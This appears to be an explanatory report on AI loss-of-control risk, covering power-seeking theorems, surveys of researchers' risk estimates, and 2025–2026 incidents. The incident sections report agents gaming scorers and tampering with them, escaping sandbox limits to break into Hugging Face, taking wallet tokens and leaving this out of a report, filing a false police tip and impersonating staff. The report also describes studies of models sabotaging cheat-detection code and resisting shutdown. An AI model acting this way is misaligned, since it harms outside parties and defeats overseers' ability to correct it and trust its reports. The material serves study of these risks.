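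### Where the alarming numbers come from

Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome for a coding agent, including every future request, piece of data and test log, might take terabytes. The designers might need to specify millions or billions of alternative outcomes, and nobody could supply millions of terabytes of information about their preferences.

The formula gives a result that large only with extreme inputs. With the threshold at 0.5, lowering the baseline from 0.01 to one in a million raises the bracketed term only from 2.3 bits to about 9. To raise it to a terabyte, the baseline would have to be about 1/2^(16 trillion).

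Picking out a safe record of an outcome could take far less information than the record holds, because most of the details don't matter to safety. The minute at which someone ran a test, for example, makes no difference to whether the lights stay on. A one-terabyte record holds 8 trillion binary digits, and picking out a safe one would take a full terabyte if safety depended on every digit. If safety depended on only 8,000 of the digits, it would take 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte. With a million alternatives, the minimum would then be about half a gigabyte.

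The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so the AI can't use what it learns about one to predict another. For example, knowing that people hate being locked in a grey room wouldn't help it predict how they feel about being locked in a blue one. This is the least realistic assumption in the proof, and it is why the designers have to describe so many outcomes separately.

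To deal with this, Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes come in groups, and all outcomes in a group have the same value. The AI still can't infer anything about one group from another. The *p* in the formula becomes the attainability of a whole group. They argue that *p* could be as low as before, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together.

That seems right for outcomes that differ in a few details but wrong for broad groups of outcomes. There are many ways to keep the electricity on, and an AI that found one blocked could usually try another. Suppose a capable AI could achieve an outcome in the most attainable group half the time. With the threshold and baseline from the first calculation, the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to fewer than 5. So the size of the problem depends mainly on how well an AI can generalise from the preferences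 it knows about. Marklund and colleagues leave most of that question to future work.

Language models already generalise well from their training examples, but, as Soares warned, an AI searching for a high score might find the cases where the models' judgement fails. The independence assumption overstates the difficulty of the designers' task, though assuming perfect generalisation would understate it.

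Like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, Marklund and colleagues assume that the objective is fixed. Designers have to specify it before the AI learns about its surroundings, which is why they need to plan for so many possibilities. They could specify much less at the start if the AI asked questions or if they could correct it as it worked.

The theorem may not describe today's AI systems very well either. Companies often stop training a model before it has fully learned to maximise its reward, then release it without further changes. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a model isn't explicitly optimising an objective while people use it. Some researchers worry that it may behave as if it were, but nobody has proved when it would.

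### Weak enough to be useful

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They penalise an AI for departing from the harmless behaviour of a robot that knows nothing. With an overwhelming penalty, the AI does nothing useful. With no penalty, it is free to pursue a bad objective to a catastrophic end. They prove that between these extremes there is some objective and some strength of penalty that make the AI better than the contemporary value, even if the objective contains very little information. (The proof needs some of the harmless behaviours to be better than others, or the AI would have nothing to choose between.)

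An AI that stopped at the third row of the toy table, for example, would have done only good, even though its objective omitted freedom. Developers apply similar limits when they penalise a chatbot for drifting from its earlier behaviour or end its training early. But the theorem doesn't specify how strong the penalty should be, and the benefit it guarantees could be tiny. A stricter limit also makes an AI less useful, which gives competing companies a reason to loosen it.

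### Do most goals give an AI a reason to seek power?

People can revise an objective only while the AI lets them, so the danger of an incomplete objective depends largely on whether the AI would resist changes to it. Instrumental convergence implies that it often would, and several researchers have tried to prove this mathematically. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) examines two of the best-known attempts.

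Alexander Turner and colleagues published a relevant proof in 2021. They imagine an agent that moves between states of the world and gets a reward that depends on which state it is in. One state is being shut down, and the agent can never leave it. In a simplified version of their argument, the agent has to choose one of ten states to stay in for good, and someone assigns ten different rewards to them at random. Being shut down will get the highest reward only one time in ten, so nine times out of ten the agent will have a reason to avoid it.

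Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, for most ways of assigning rewards, moving to a state that leaves more options open is better. They define power as how well an agent could expect to do from a given state, averaged over the rewards it might have. From this they conjecture that a far-sighted agent would tend to gather resources at everyone else's expense.

Thorstad doesn't think this supports a prediction of catastrophe. An agent can find power useful without being willing to do anything to get it. He says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. To show that AI systems would disempower humanity, someone has to prove that they would want power enough to do so. Turner and colleagues prove only that agents often have a reason to keep their options open.

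His most effective objection is to the counting, because developers don't assign rewards at random. If someone can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her, most of the options are wicked, but a reasonably decent person is still unlikely to choose one of them. Thorstad illustrates the problem with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. With 999 active states, one shutdown state and 9,000 Dreamland states, random rewards would put the best state in Dreamland nine times out of ten.

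The reasoning that implies agents will avoid shutdown also implies that most agents in Thorstad's example should retire to count sheep. If they would, developers have an easy way to make AI safe. But if a sensible agent would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, and so wouldn't retire, then the number of states tells us little about what an agent will do. The example is a good reason not to treat the theorem as a forecast, but it doesn't show that developers will succeed in giving AI systems goals that make them accept shutdown.

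Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares made the other attempt in 2015. They divide a universe into regions and prove that an AI that doesn't care about a region will strip it of resources whenever doing so helps the AI elsewhere. Thorstad finds this unsurprising and compares it to grinding his coffee beans every morning. An AI that does care about a region will still strip it if the AI gains enough elsewhere. If the worst outcome in the region where people live would lower the AI's score by 5 points, a gain of 6 points elsewhere would be enough.

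Thorstad replies that designers could simply make the AI care a great deal about the region where people live. That isn't simple with today's methods, because companies can't write a goal directly into a model. But the theorem gives no reason to expect the AI to care little about that region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares support that expectation with a separate argument, that human preferences are complicated and an AI's are unlikely to match them.

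A newer theorem avoids part of Thorstad's criticism because it concerns a mistake that real designers might make. Designers often reward an AI for progress towards a goal as well as for reaching it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which even a small reward of this kind has severe effects. Suppose an agent earns 100 points for reaching the goal, then must spend 999 steps in an ordinary state, earning nothing, before it can try again. Its average is 0.1 points a step. If it also gets 5 points for each step it spends at a useful halfway stage, it will do far better to stay there and never reach the goal.

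An AI that received a small reward for holding money or computing power might hoard them in the same way. But the proof covers one carefully chosen example, and an agent that could reach its goal more often would have less reason to stay at the halfway stage.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning who debated instrumental convergence with Russell and others in 2019, argues, much like Pinker, that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. Turner's theorem doesn't contradict him. The agent it describes avoids shutdown but has no wish to rule anyone, and it would allow shutdown if that earned the highest reward.

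### What kind of catastrophe?

Even if all the assumptions held, none of these theorems would show that the catastrophe would be slavery or overpopulation. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, what people lose depends on what the designers leave out of the objective. In the toy example, people end up with no freedom because the objective omits it. If the designers had included freedom but omitted comfort, people would have ended up safe and free but without comfort.

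Forced labour would require an objective that rewarded something people's work could produce but omitted their rest and liberty. Even then, the AI would need a reason to use people rather than machines. The model has no workers in it, so it can't show that the AI would have such a reason. The power-seeking theorems don't show this either. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's AI takes resources from the region where people live but has no use for the people.

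Overpopulation would require an objective like the head count, which includes the number of people but not how well they live. If the designers cared about the number of people but left it out of the objective, then by the first theorem the AI would instead push that number down to its minimum, which could be zero.

Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as an outcome whose value falls below a threshold, so enslavement, overpopulation and human extinction could all count. Extinction is the closest of the three to what they describe when they imagine a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal. The robot might make a world that looks nothing like the present one, and most arbitrary goals would give it no reason to keep people in that world.

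## What have real AI systems done with badly specified objectives?

Engineers ran into incomplete objectives well before anyone proved theorems about them. In 2016 OpenAI trained an AI agent to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers used the score as the objective because a good racer normally scores well. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing. It circled there, catching fire and hitting other boats, and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players did on average. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) cites the boat as an early example of reward hacking, which the company blames for a much more serious failure.

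For a takeover to end in subjugation, an AI would have to be capable, have a wrong aim, be able to overpower people, and have a reason to keep them alive under its control. The boat illustrates only the wrong aim. It could not act outside its game, and the researchers could stop it at any time.

### Cheating and flattery

In 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do without human help, found leading language models reward hacking in its tests. By then, many models wrote out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they acted. METR ran simple automated monitors over that text to find and catalogue cheating. Its *Progress Report* (2025) concludes that the models were aware users didn't want them to cheat, and cheated anyway.

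These models could describe what the user wanted but still used a method that scored better. Loosemore and Pinker had doubted that a clever machine could get its instructions so wrong. Some researchers question whether a chain of thought reveals a model's real reasons, but METR also found that when a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for a monitor to notice that the model had used it.

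An AI can also satisfy a measure without doing what people need, even if it doesn't cheat. When METR gave an agent a small set of real software tasks, the agent's code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed human review. Both findings come from tests that METR controlled, so they are evidence of a wrong aim but little evidence of whether an AI could overpower anyone to pursue it.

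The closest real example of a goal like "make people happy" is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released in April 2025. OpenAI had added a reward based on whether users gave the model's answers a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The updated model flattered users, praised bad ideas and encouraged users' anger and doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company later explained that the new reward had weakened the influence of its main one, which had been limiting flattery.

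OpenAI's standard tests and a small user trial had gone well. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI used a thumbs-up as a proxy for a helpful answer, much as Hibbard used a smile as a proxy for happiness. Users could report whether they liked an answer, but they were less able to judge whether it had done them any good.

Training favoured answers that people approved of, so the model flattered users without needing a plan to manipulate them. Hundreds of millions of people used a product with this wrong aim. But OpenAI replaced the objective as soon as it recognised the problem. The model had no power to prevent this, and the flattered users were also free to leave.

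### From cheating to other misconduct

A small fault in an objective would matter more if a system learned from it to misbehave in other ways. Uuk and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Carson Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. In fewer than one in a hundred trials, the models then rewrote the code that calculated their reward, although nobody had trained them to do that. Further training meant to make them behave better didn't eliminate the tampering.

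Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a more realistic case in November 2025. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training programme where those cheats would work. After learning to cheat, the model also did worse on tests of other misconduct, such as deceiving people and cooperating with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to help with software to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of trials.

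Their most effective remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model kept cheating, but most of its other misconduct disappeared. As in Betley and colleagues' experiments with insecure code, the wider misconduct seems to have depended on whether the training examples implied that the assistant was doing something wrong.

Anthropic's study has some bearing on whether an AI could overpower people, as well as on whether it could have the wrong aim, because a model that sabotaged the tools for catching it would be harder to control. But the researchers chose tasks they knew were vulnerable and told the model how to exploit them. They didn't test how the model would treat people who could no longer stop it.

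### How good is the evidence?

In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of this kind. They looked for eight properties that writers on loss of control consider dangerous in an AI, and graded the evidence for each on three kinds of validity. A driving test, for example, has construct validity if it measures driving rather than familiarity with the examiner's favourite route. It has content validity if it covers all the important parts of driving, such as motorways and parking, and external validity if people who pass also drive well without an examiner in the car.

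Three authors independently rated each study as "reasonable", "needing caution" or "insufficient" on each kind of validity, and the majority rating was used. If any of these ratings was "insufficient", the evidence was classed as speculative. Otherwise, at least two "reasonable" ratings made the property highly plausible, or highly implausible if the finding was negative, and fewer than two made the evidence weak. Some studies covered several properties, so the 19 studies produced 25 assessments.

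| Property | Assessments | Verdict | Range from strict to generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting without help) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself and keeping the copies running) | 2 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
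| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (using knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

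Uuk and colleagues summarise the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible", meaning that some studies point towards it but all of those studies have serious weaknesses. It doesn't mean that loss of control is unlikely. They don't combine the eight verdicts into one estimate because nobody knows how the properties would add up.

The main weakness is external validity, for which no study earned a "reasonable" rating. The two studies of self-preservation show why. Aengus Lynch and colleagues put 16 leading models in fictional crises where they faced shutdown, and the models often took harmful action to prevent it. But the scenarios offered no harmless way for a model to keep pursuing its goal, and the models sometimes argued from the interests of the company they worked for. They might have been solving a puzzle or playing a role. In the other study, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues found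 that models tried to protect their preferences from retraining, but did so much less often when the researchers removed explicit information about the threat.

The two studies of replication disagree. One team reported that AI systems could copy themselves, while another tested the separate skills that replication requires and found that models fell short. Neither followed a system through the full process of acquiring resources, avoiding detection and keeping its copies running. The best evidence came from a study of situational awareness with a negative result, the only one to reach a judgment of "highly implausible".

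Similar verdicts in the table can rest on unequal evidence. Strategic deception has seven assessments and remains at least weakly plausible under strict scoring. Goal misgeneralisation has only one, of the insecure-code experiment, which Uuk and colleagues suspect may not have involved goal misgeneralisation. The raters all agreed on 45 of the 75 scores and split three ways on only one.

Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, and striking results attract more attention than null ones, so the selection probably favoured evidence of danger. Even so, the evidence was weak. But the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and better evidence may be impossible to collect responsibly, because testing whether an AI can spread on the open internet would mean releasing it there.

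Most of the eight properties concern an AI's abilities, its aims or its resistance to control, so they bear on the first three links. None of them concerns what an AI would want with people after a takeover. The assessment also leaves out passive loss of control, so it can't test the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026, reached the opposite conclusion from Uuk and colleagues on situational awareness. It found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. The two reviews differ partly because they measure different things, and spotting a test requires much less than general self-knowledge. They probably also differ because Uuk and colleagues assessed older models.

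If Bengio and colleagues are right, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently, as a driver does with an examiner in the car. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before a company releases a model.

### A test that stopped measuring

METR ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR usually measures a model by its time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained details of the expected answer.

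The result depended on how METR counted the cheats. When it counted them as failures, the time horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it discarded them, the estimate rose to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end of which is more than five years of full-time work. When it counted them as successes, the estimate passed 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

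So the model's wrong aim made it harder to tell how capable it was. METR relied instead on other test scores and the general trend in AI progress, and judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of competing models. METR thought limited ability was still the main thing preventing a catastrophic loss of control.

METR also found the open cheating reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI had noticed misconduct and told METR about it, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. If OpenAI could catch this, it would probably also catch something worse, such as systematic power-seeking, partly because it avoids penalising a model for what it writes in its chain of thought. Such penalties could teach the model to hide its intentions.

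By the same reasoning, METR would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that telling a well-behaved model from one that hides its misbehavior would take deep access to a company's internal systems, and it had less access than that for this evaluation. OpenAI reviewed the post before publication, and although METR changed none of its conclusions, it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

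METR had more access for a wider study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, concludes that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Weeks later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks, and had relaxed its usual safeguards to find out what the models could do. It meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the agents got round both restrictions and began sharing discoveries on an unauthorised message board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face and obtained a limited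 amount of private information.

METR and Redwood Research investigated together. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI attributes most of the attack to an internal research model that it had not intended to release.

The investigators read the agents' chains of thought and found that their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Some agents wanted the answers to their test, and others wanted access that the group could share. Early accounts had suggested that the agents were looking for the answers, and in July, Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

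Most agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating. They had read that the scorer would also check whether they had solved each task properly, and they expected it to disqualify them. But OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. According to OpenAI, the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked. Complex cheating had also become more frequent during a training run that rewarded it and contributed to the main model. OpenAI says this may have contributed to the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish whether particular training runs caused it.

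The incident is the clearest real example so far of something like instrumental convergence. Passing a test is a modest goal, but it gave the agents reasons to seek access, information and allies. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered whatever might be useful to the group, which they called a "swarm" or "collective". One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another then told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

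Some agents deliberately ended their own runs because this would reveal something about the scorer to the others. In theory, self-preservation is useful only as a means to a goal, so an agent that shares its goal with others might well sacrifice itself. The investigators also found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although they often tried to hide their cheating from the scorer.

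Bengio and colleagues' three conditions for severe loss of control were all present on a small scale. The agents were skilled at breaking into computers, tended to cheat, and had an opportunity in their surroundings. The incident therefore supports the first two links of the chain better than any laboratory study.

It supports the third only in part. The agents overcame the defences of two companies, including OpenAI, where they gained control of part of its research computing. But OpenAI didn't notice the attack until 19 July, and then it began shutting the agents down. The agents had got past people who hadn't noticed them, which is easier than defeating people who are trying to stop them.

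The fourth link is missing altogether. No agent had any known use for Hugging Face's staff, as workers or as captives.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, added that it "might be the last one we get". OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour and reasoning, and nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July. The investigators didn't examine how well the company's safeguards worked.

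Other companies' systems have misbehaved too. *AI Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions in UK Cyber Tests* (Jungco, 2026) reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic acted without permission in British tests, including by deceiving people and trying to plant malicious code.

### Later incidents in 2026

Companies searched their records after July and found more cases. On 26 June, an OpenAI research model building a cryptocurrency application ran short of test tokens, which have no real value, and took some from a stranger's digital wallet. According to Kiến Thức's *AI OpenAI tự biện minh rồi lấy tiền từ ví crypto lạ*, the model first considered whether this was unethical and decided that the tokens looked abandoned. It left the episode out of its final report, and OpenAI did not discover this until 25 September.

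The omission was more serious than the theft, which was trivial. Someone who judged the model by whether it finished the job and filed a satisfactory report would have given it full marks. People can correct an objective only if they find out that something has gone wrong, and in this case OpenAI took three months to find out.

Anthropic disclosed several incidents on 9 October. According to *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026), its agents had sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police, submitted a federal form after being told not to, and used a flaw in a state website to get data without paying. Unlike a faked test result, these actions affected people outside the company, but none gave an agent lasting power over anyone.

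An experiment in October was closer to the old stories about careless wishes. A research company, Trajectory Labs, gave agents an impossible task and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. The task was to obtain the official answers to mathematics problems that were supposedly from an Epoch AI test but didn't exist. According to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, about 40 agents tried to get confidential information from Epoch AI's real website, and some posed as its staff. When the experimenters switched to a copy of the site, some agents found their way back to the original.

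Nobody had told the agents to attack anything, but the instruction mentioned persistence and left out limits that a human researcher would have taken for granted. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. Epoch AI also set up a channel for the agents to write to its staff, and received 487 messages in three hours. In this case, people were useful to the agents as a possible source of access. That gives an AI a reason to pester or deceive people, but no reason to keep them once it has access.

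OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that an agent had written, but never run, scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing emails to someone with no right to see them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI suspects this was a side effect of training the model to resist malicious instructions hidden in the text it reads, but isn't sure.

Russell has described the July break-in as one of several "significant loss of control events". A United Nations scientific panel uses the term for situations in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. By that definition he is probably right about the break-in, because OpenAI couldn't direct or constrain agents whose activity it hadn't understood. But the agents never controlled the people who had built them, as enslavement would require.

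The number of incidents is uncertain. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking into tens of thousands of cases in which their agents breached security. A number that high might mean that agents misbehave often, that companies have become better at noticing, or both. Nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out.

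People may also blame AI for failures that it didn't cause. When computer problems hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and America's aviation regulator in November, the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, repeated a contact's suspicion that a superintelligence was responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports the later explanations: a network capacity problem at Microsoft, a software bug at the bank and a router installation at the regulator.

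## How likely do researchers think loss of control is, and are the scenarios too speculative to use?

No AI takeover has ever happened, so nobody can work out its probability by counting past cases. Estimates rely on people's judgement instead. They range from practically zero to more than 75 per cent, partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they are answering different questions.

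### What the surveys ask

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) is one of the largest polls of AI researchers, with 2,778 respondents. Katja Grace's survey team wrote to people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and about 15 per cent replied. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

The question that made headlines had three versions, and each respondent saw only one. In the general version, Grace and colleagues asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One of the other versions specified people's inability to control AI as the cause, and the other set a time limit of 100 years.

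| Version | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Caused by inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control is only one way AI could bring about this outcome, so the outcome can't be more likely through loss of control than through all AI causes combined. Yet the median estimate for the loss-of-control version is twice as high. Different people answered each version, and most chose round numbers, so a small difference between the groups can move the median from 5% to 10%. Naming a cause may also have made the outcome easier to imagine.

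The answers also varied widely around the median of 5 per cent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 per cent of answers to the general version of the question ran from 0 to 70 per cent, and that the mean was 16.2 per cent.

Grace's team ran the next edition in December 2024, more than 18 months before the break-in at Hugging Face, and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer to the general version had doubled to 10 per cent. The mean had risen only to 18.3 per cent, so the doubling probably overstates how much opinion changed. In 2023, just under half of the respondents to the general version gave at least 10 per cent. In the new edition, across all three versions combined, just over half of respondents did, and a quarter gave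 at least 25 per cent.

Only about a tenth of the people invited to the new edition replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to take part. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Christiano worked through an example in which 18 of every 100 researchers would give a probability of at least 10 per cent, and were three times as likely to reply as the rest. That group would then make up about 40 per cent of respondents instead of 18 per cent. Nobody knows whether the real bias is that large. The sample probably also has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

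The respondents' forecasts about technology are another reason not to take the exact figures too seriously. They gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When Grace's team asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the date moved to 2098. Portfolio notes that the definitions differ somewhat, but that difference doesn't obviously explain a 56-year gap.

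### Does anyone ask about enslavement?

None of the three versions mentions enslavement. Permanent slavery would count as severe disempowerment, but so might a comfortable life under an AI that nobody could remove from power. The survey figures are therefore an upper limit on the probability of permanent enslavement, and they don't show how much lower that probability is. The general version would also cover slavery under human rulers if advances in AI had made it possible.

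Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The closest to enslavement was authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, which 73 per cent of respondents thought deserved substantial or extreme concern. Others involved people losing their economic power or their role in making decisions. The list did not include forced labour for an AI or overpopulation.

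Writers outside the surveys also group extinction with permanent disempowerment. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts into three camps. Those in the "extinction doctrine" camp expect people to lose control of superintelligence and then suffer either extinction or permanent disempowerment, which the paper also calls "permanent subjugation".

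In a 2022 forecasting tournament, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked about extinction separately from other outcomes. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave a median probability of 0.38 per cent that AI would make humanity extinct by 2100, and AI experts gave 3 per cent, according to Grace and colleagues. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, so a world in which AI enslaved eight billion people would not have counted. Subtracting these figures from the AI Impacts medians wouldn't give the probability of disempowerment, because the respondents and deadlines differed.

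Christiano is one of the few people who have given separate figures for takeover and death. In "My views on 'doom'" (2023), he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent and the chance that most people would die because of one at 11 per cent. That leaves 11 per cent for takeovers that most people survive, but he didn't say how the survivors would live.

### The estimates of 2026

In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, several well-known researchers gave their own estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that this was his personal view and that he considers the risk from today's models low. The summary of Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance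 AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributes the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and gives the deadline as "this decade", about six years earlier.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10 per cent within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he also said "nobody knows how to estimate it". CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reports that Tegmark puts the chance of losing control in the next few decades "way above 50%" if there is a completely unfettered race to build billions of superintelligent robots. His figure is much higher than Hinton's, but he was answering a different question and did not estimate the chance of extinction or of such a race.

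The highest figures come from people who have worked at the leading companies. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who puts the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly puts it at 70 per cent. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who gives at least 10 per cent and calls that "ridiculously high".

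| Who | Event | By when | Estimate | Would lasting enslavement count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | Median 10% | Yes |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | Median 0.38% | No |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | Median 3% | No |
| Hubinger | AI kills everyone | About 2036 | Over 10% | No |
| Hinton | AI kills everyone | About 2036 | About 10% | No |
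| Irving | Extinction | Not stated | About 50% | No |
| Williams | Extinction, without regulation or a slowdown | About 2029 | 70% | No |
| Tegmark | Loss of control, in an unfettered race | Next few decades | "Way above 50%" | Yes |

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that such a probability is uninformative without its time span and assumptions, and the table supports this. The table also includes several people chosen because they had alarming views. Irving and Nanda both appear in a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that its sample is unrepresentative. Christiano gave no number in September. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes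 him on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if nothing changed. The word "catastrophic" can mislead here, because the examples of a catastrophe were a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and one large hurricane can cause financial losses that large.

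Kauk asked 241 language models AI Impacts' general question, and their median answer was also 10 per cent. Their answers varied far less than those of the human researchers. This result does not independently support the figure, because the models were trained on text that includes the human surveys, and 18 per cent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

### Carlsmith's calculation

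In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, which made his reasoning easier to check. He considered systems that are highly capable, can make plans, and understand how power would help them carry those plans out. He gave each step a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability |
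|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 0.65 |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 0.80 |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 0.40 |
| Some of the systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 0.40 |
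| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 |

Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. Someone who now thinks the first step is certain, but accepts his other original figures, would get 7.9 per cent.

Small disagreements about the probability of each step produce a large disagreement about the result. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points gives 12 per cent, and lowering them by ten gives 1.8 per cent. Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed much more than that. Soares's estimate was more than 77 per cent, nearly four million times Thorstad's 0.00002 per cent.

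Yudkowsky warns that dividing an event into many steps can make it seem less likely than it is. People tend to give every step a moderate probability without considering what they would have learned if the earlier steps had happened. For example, if AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, a forecaster who had thought them easy to contain should be less confident that they would be contained at the next step. There may also be routes to catastrophe that skip a step. Carlsmith discussed this problem himself, and it is a good reason to treat his 5 per cent estimate as an organised opinion rather than a measurement.

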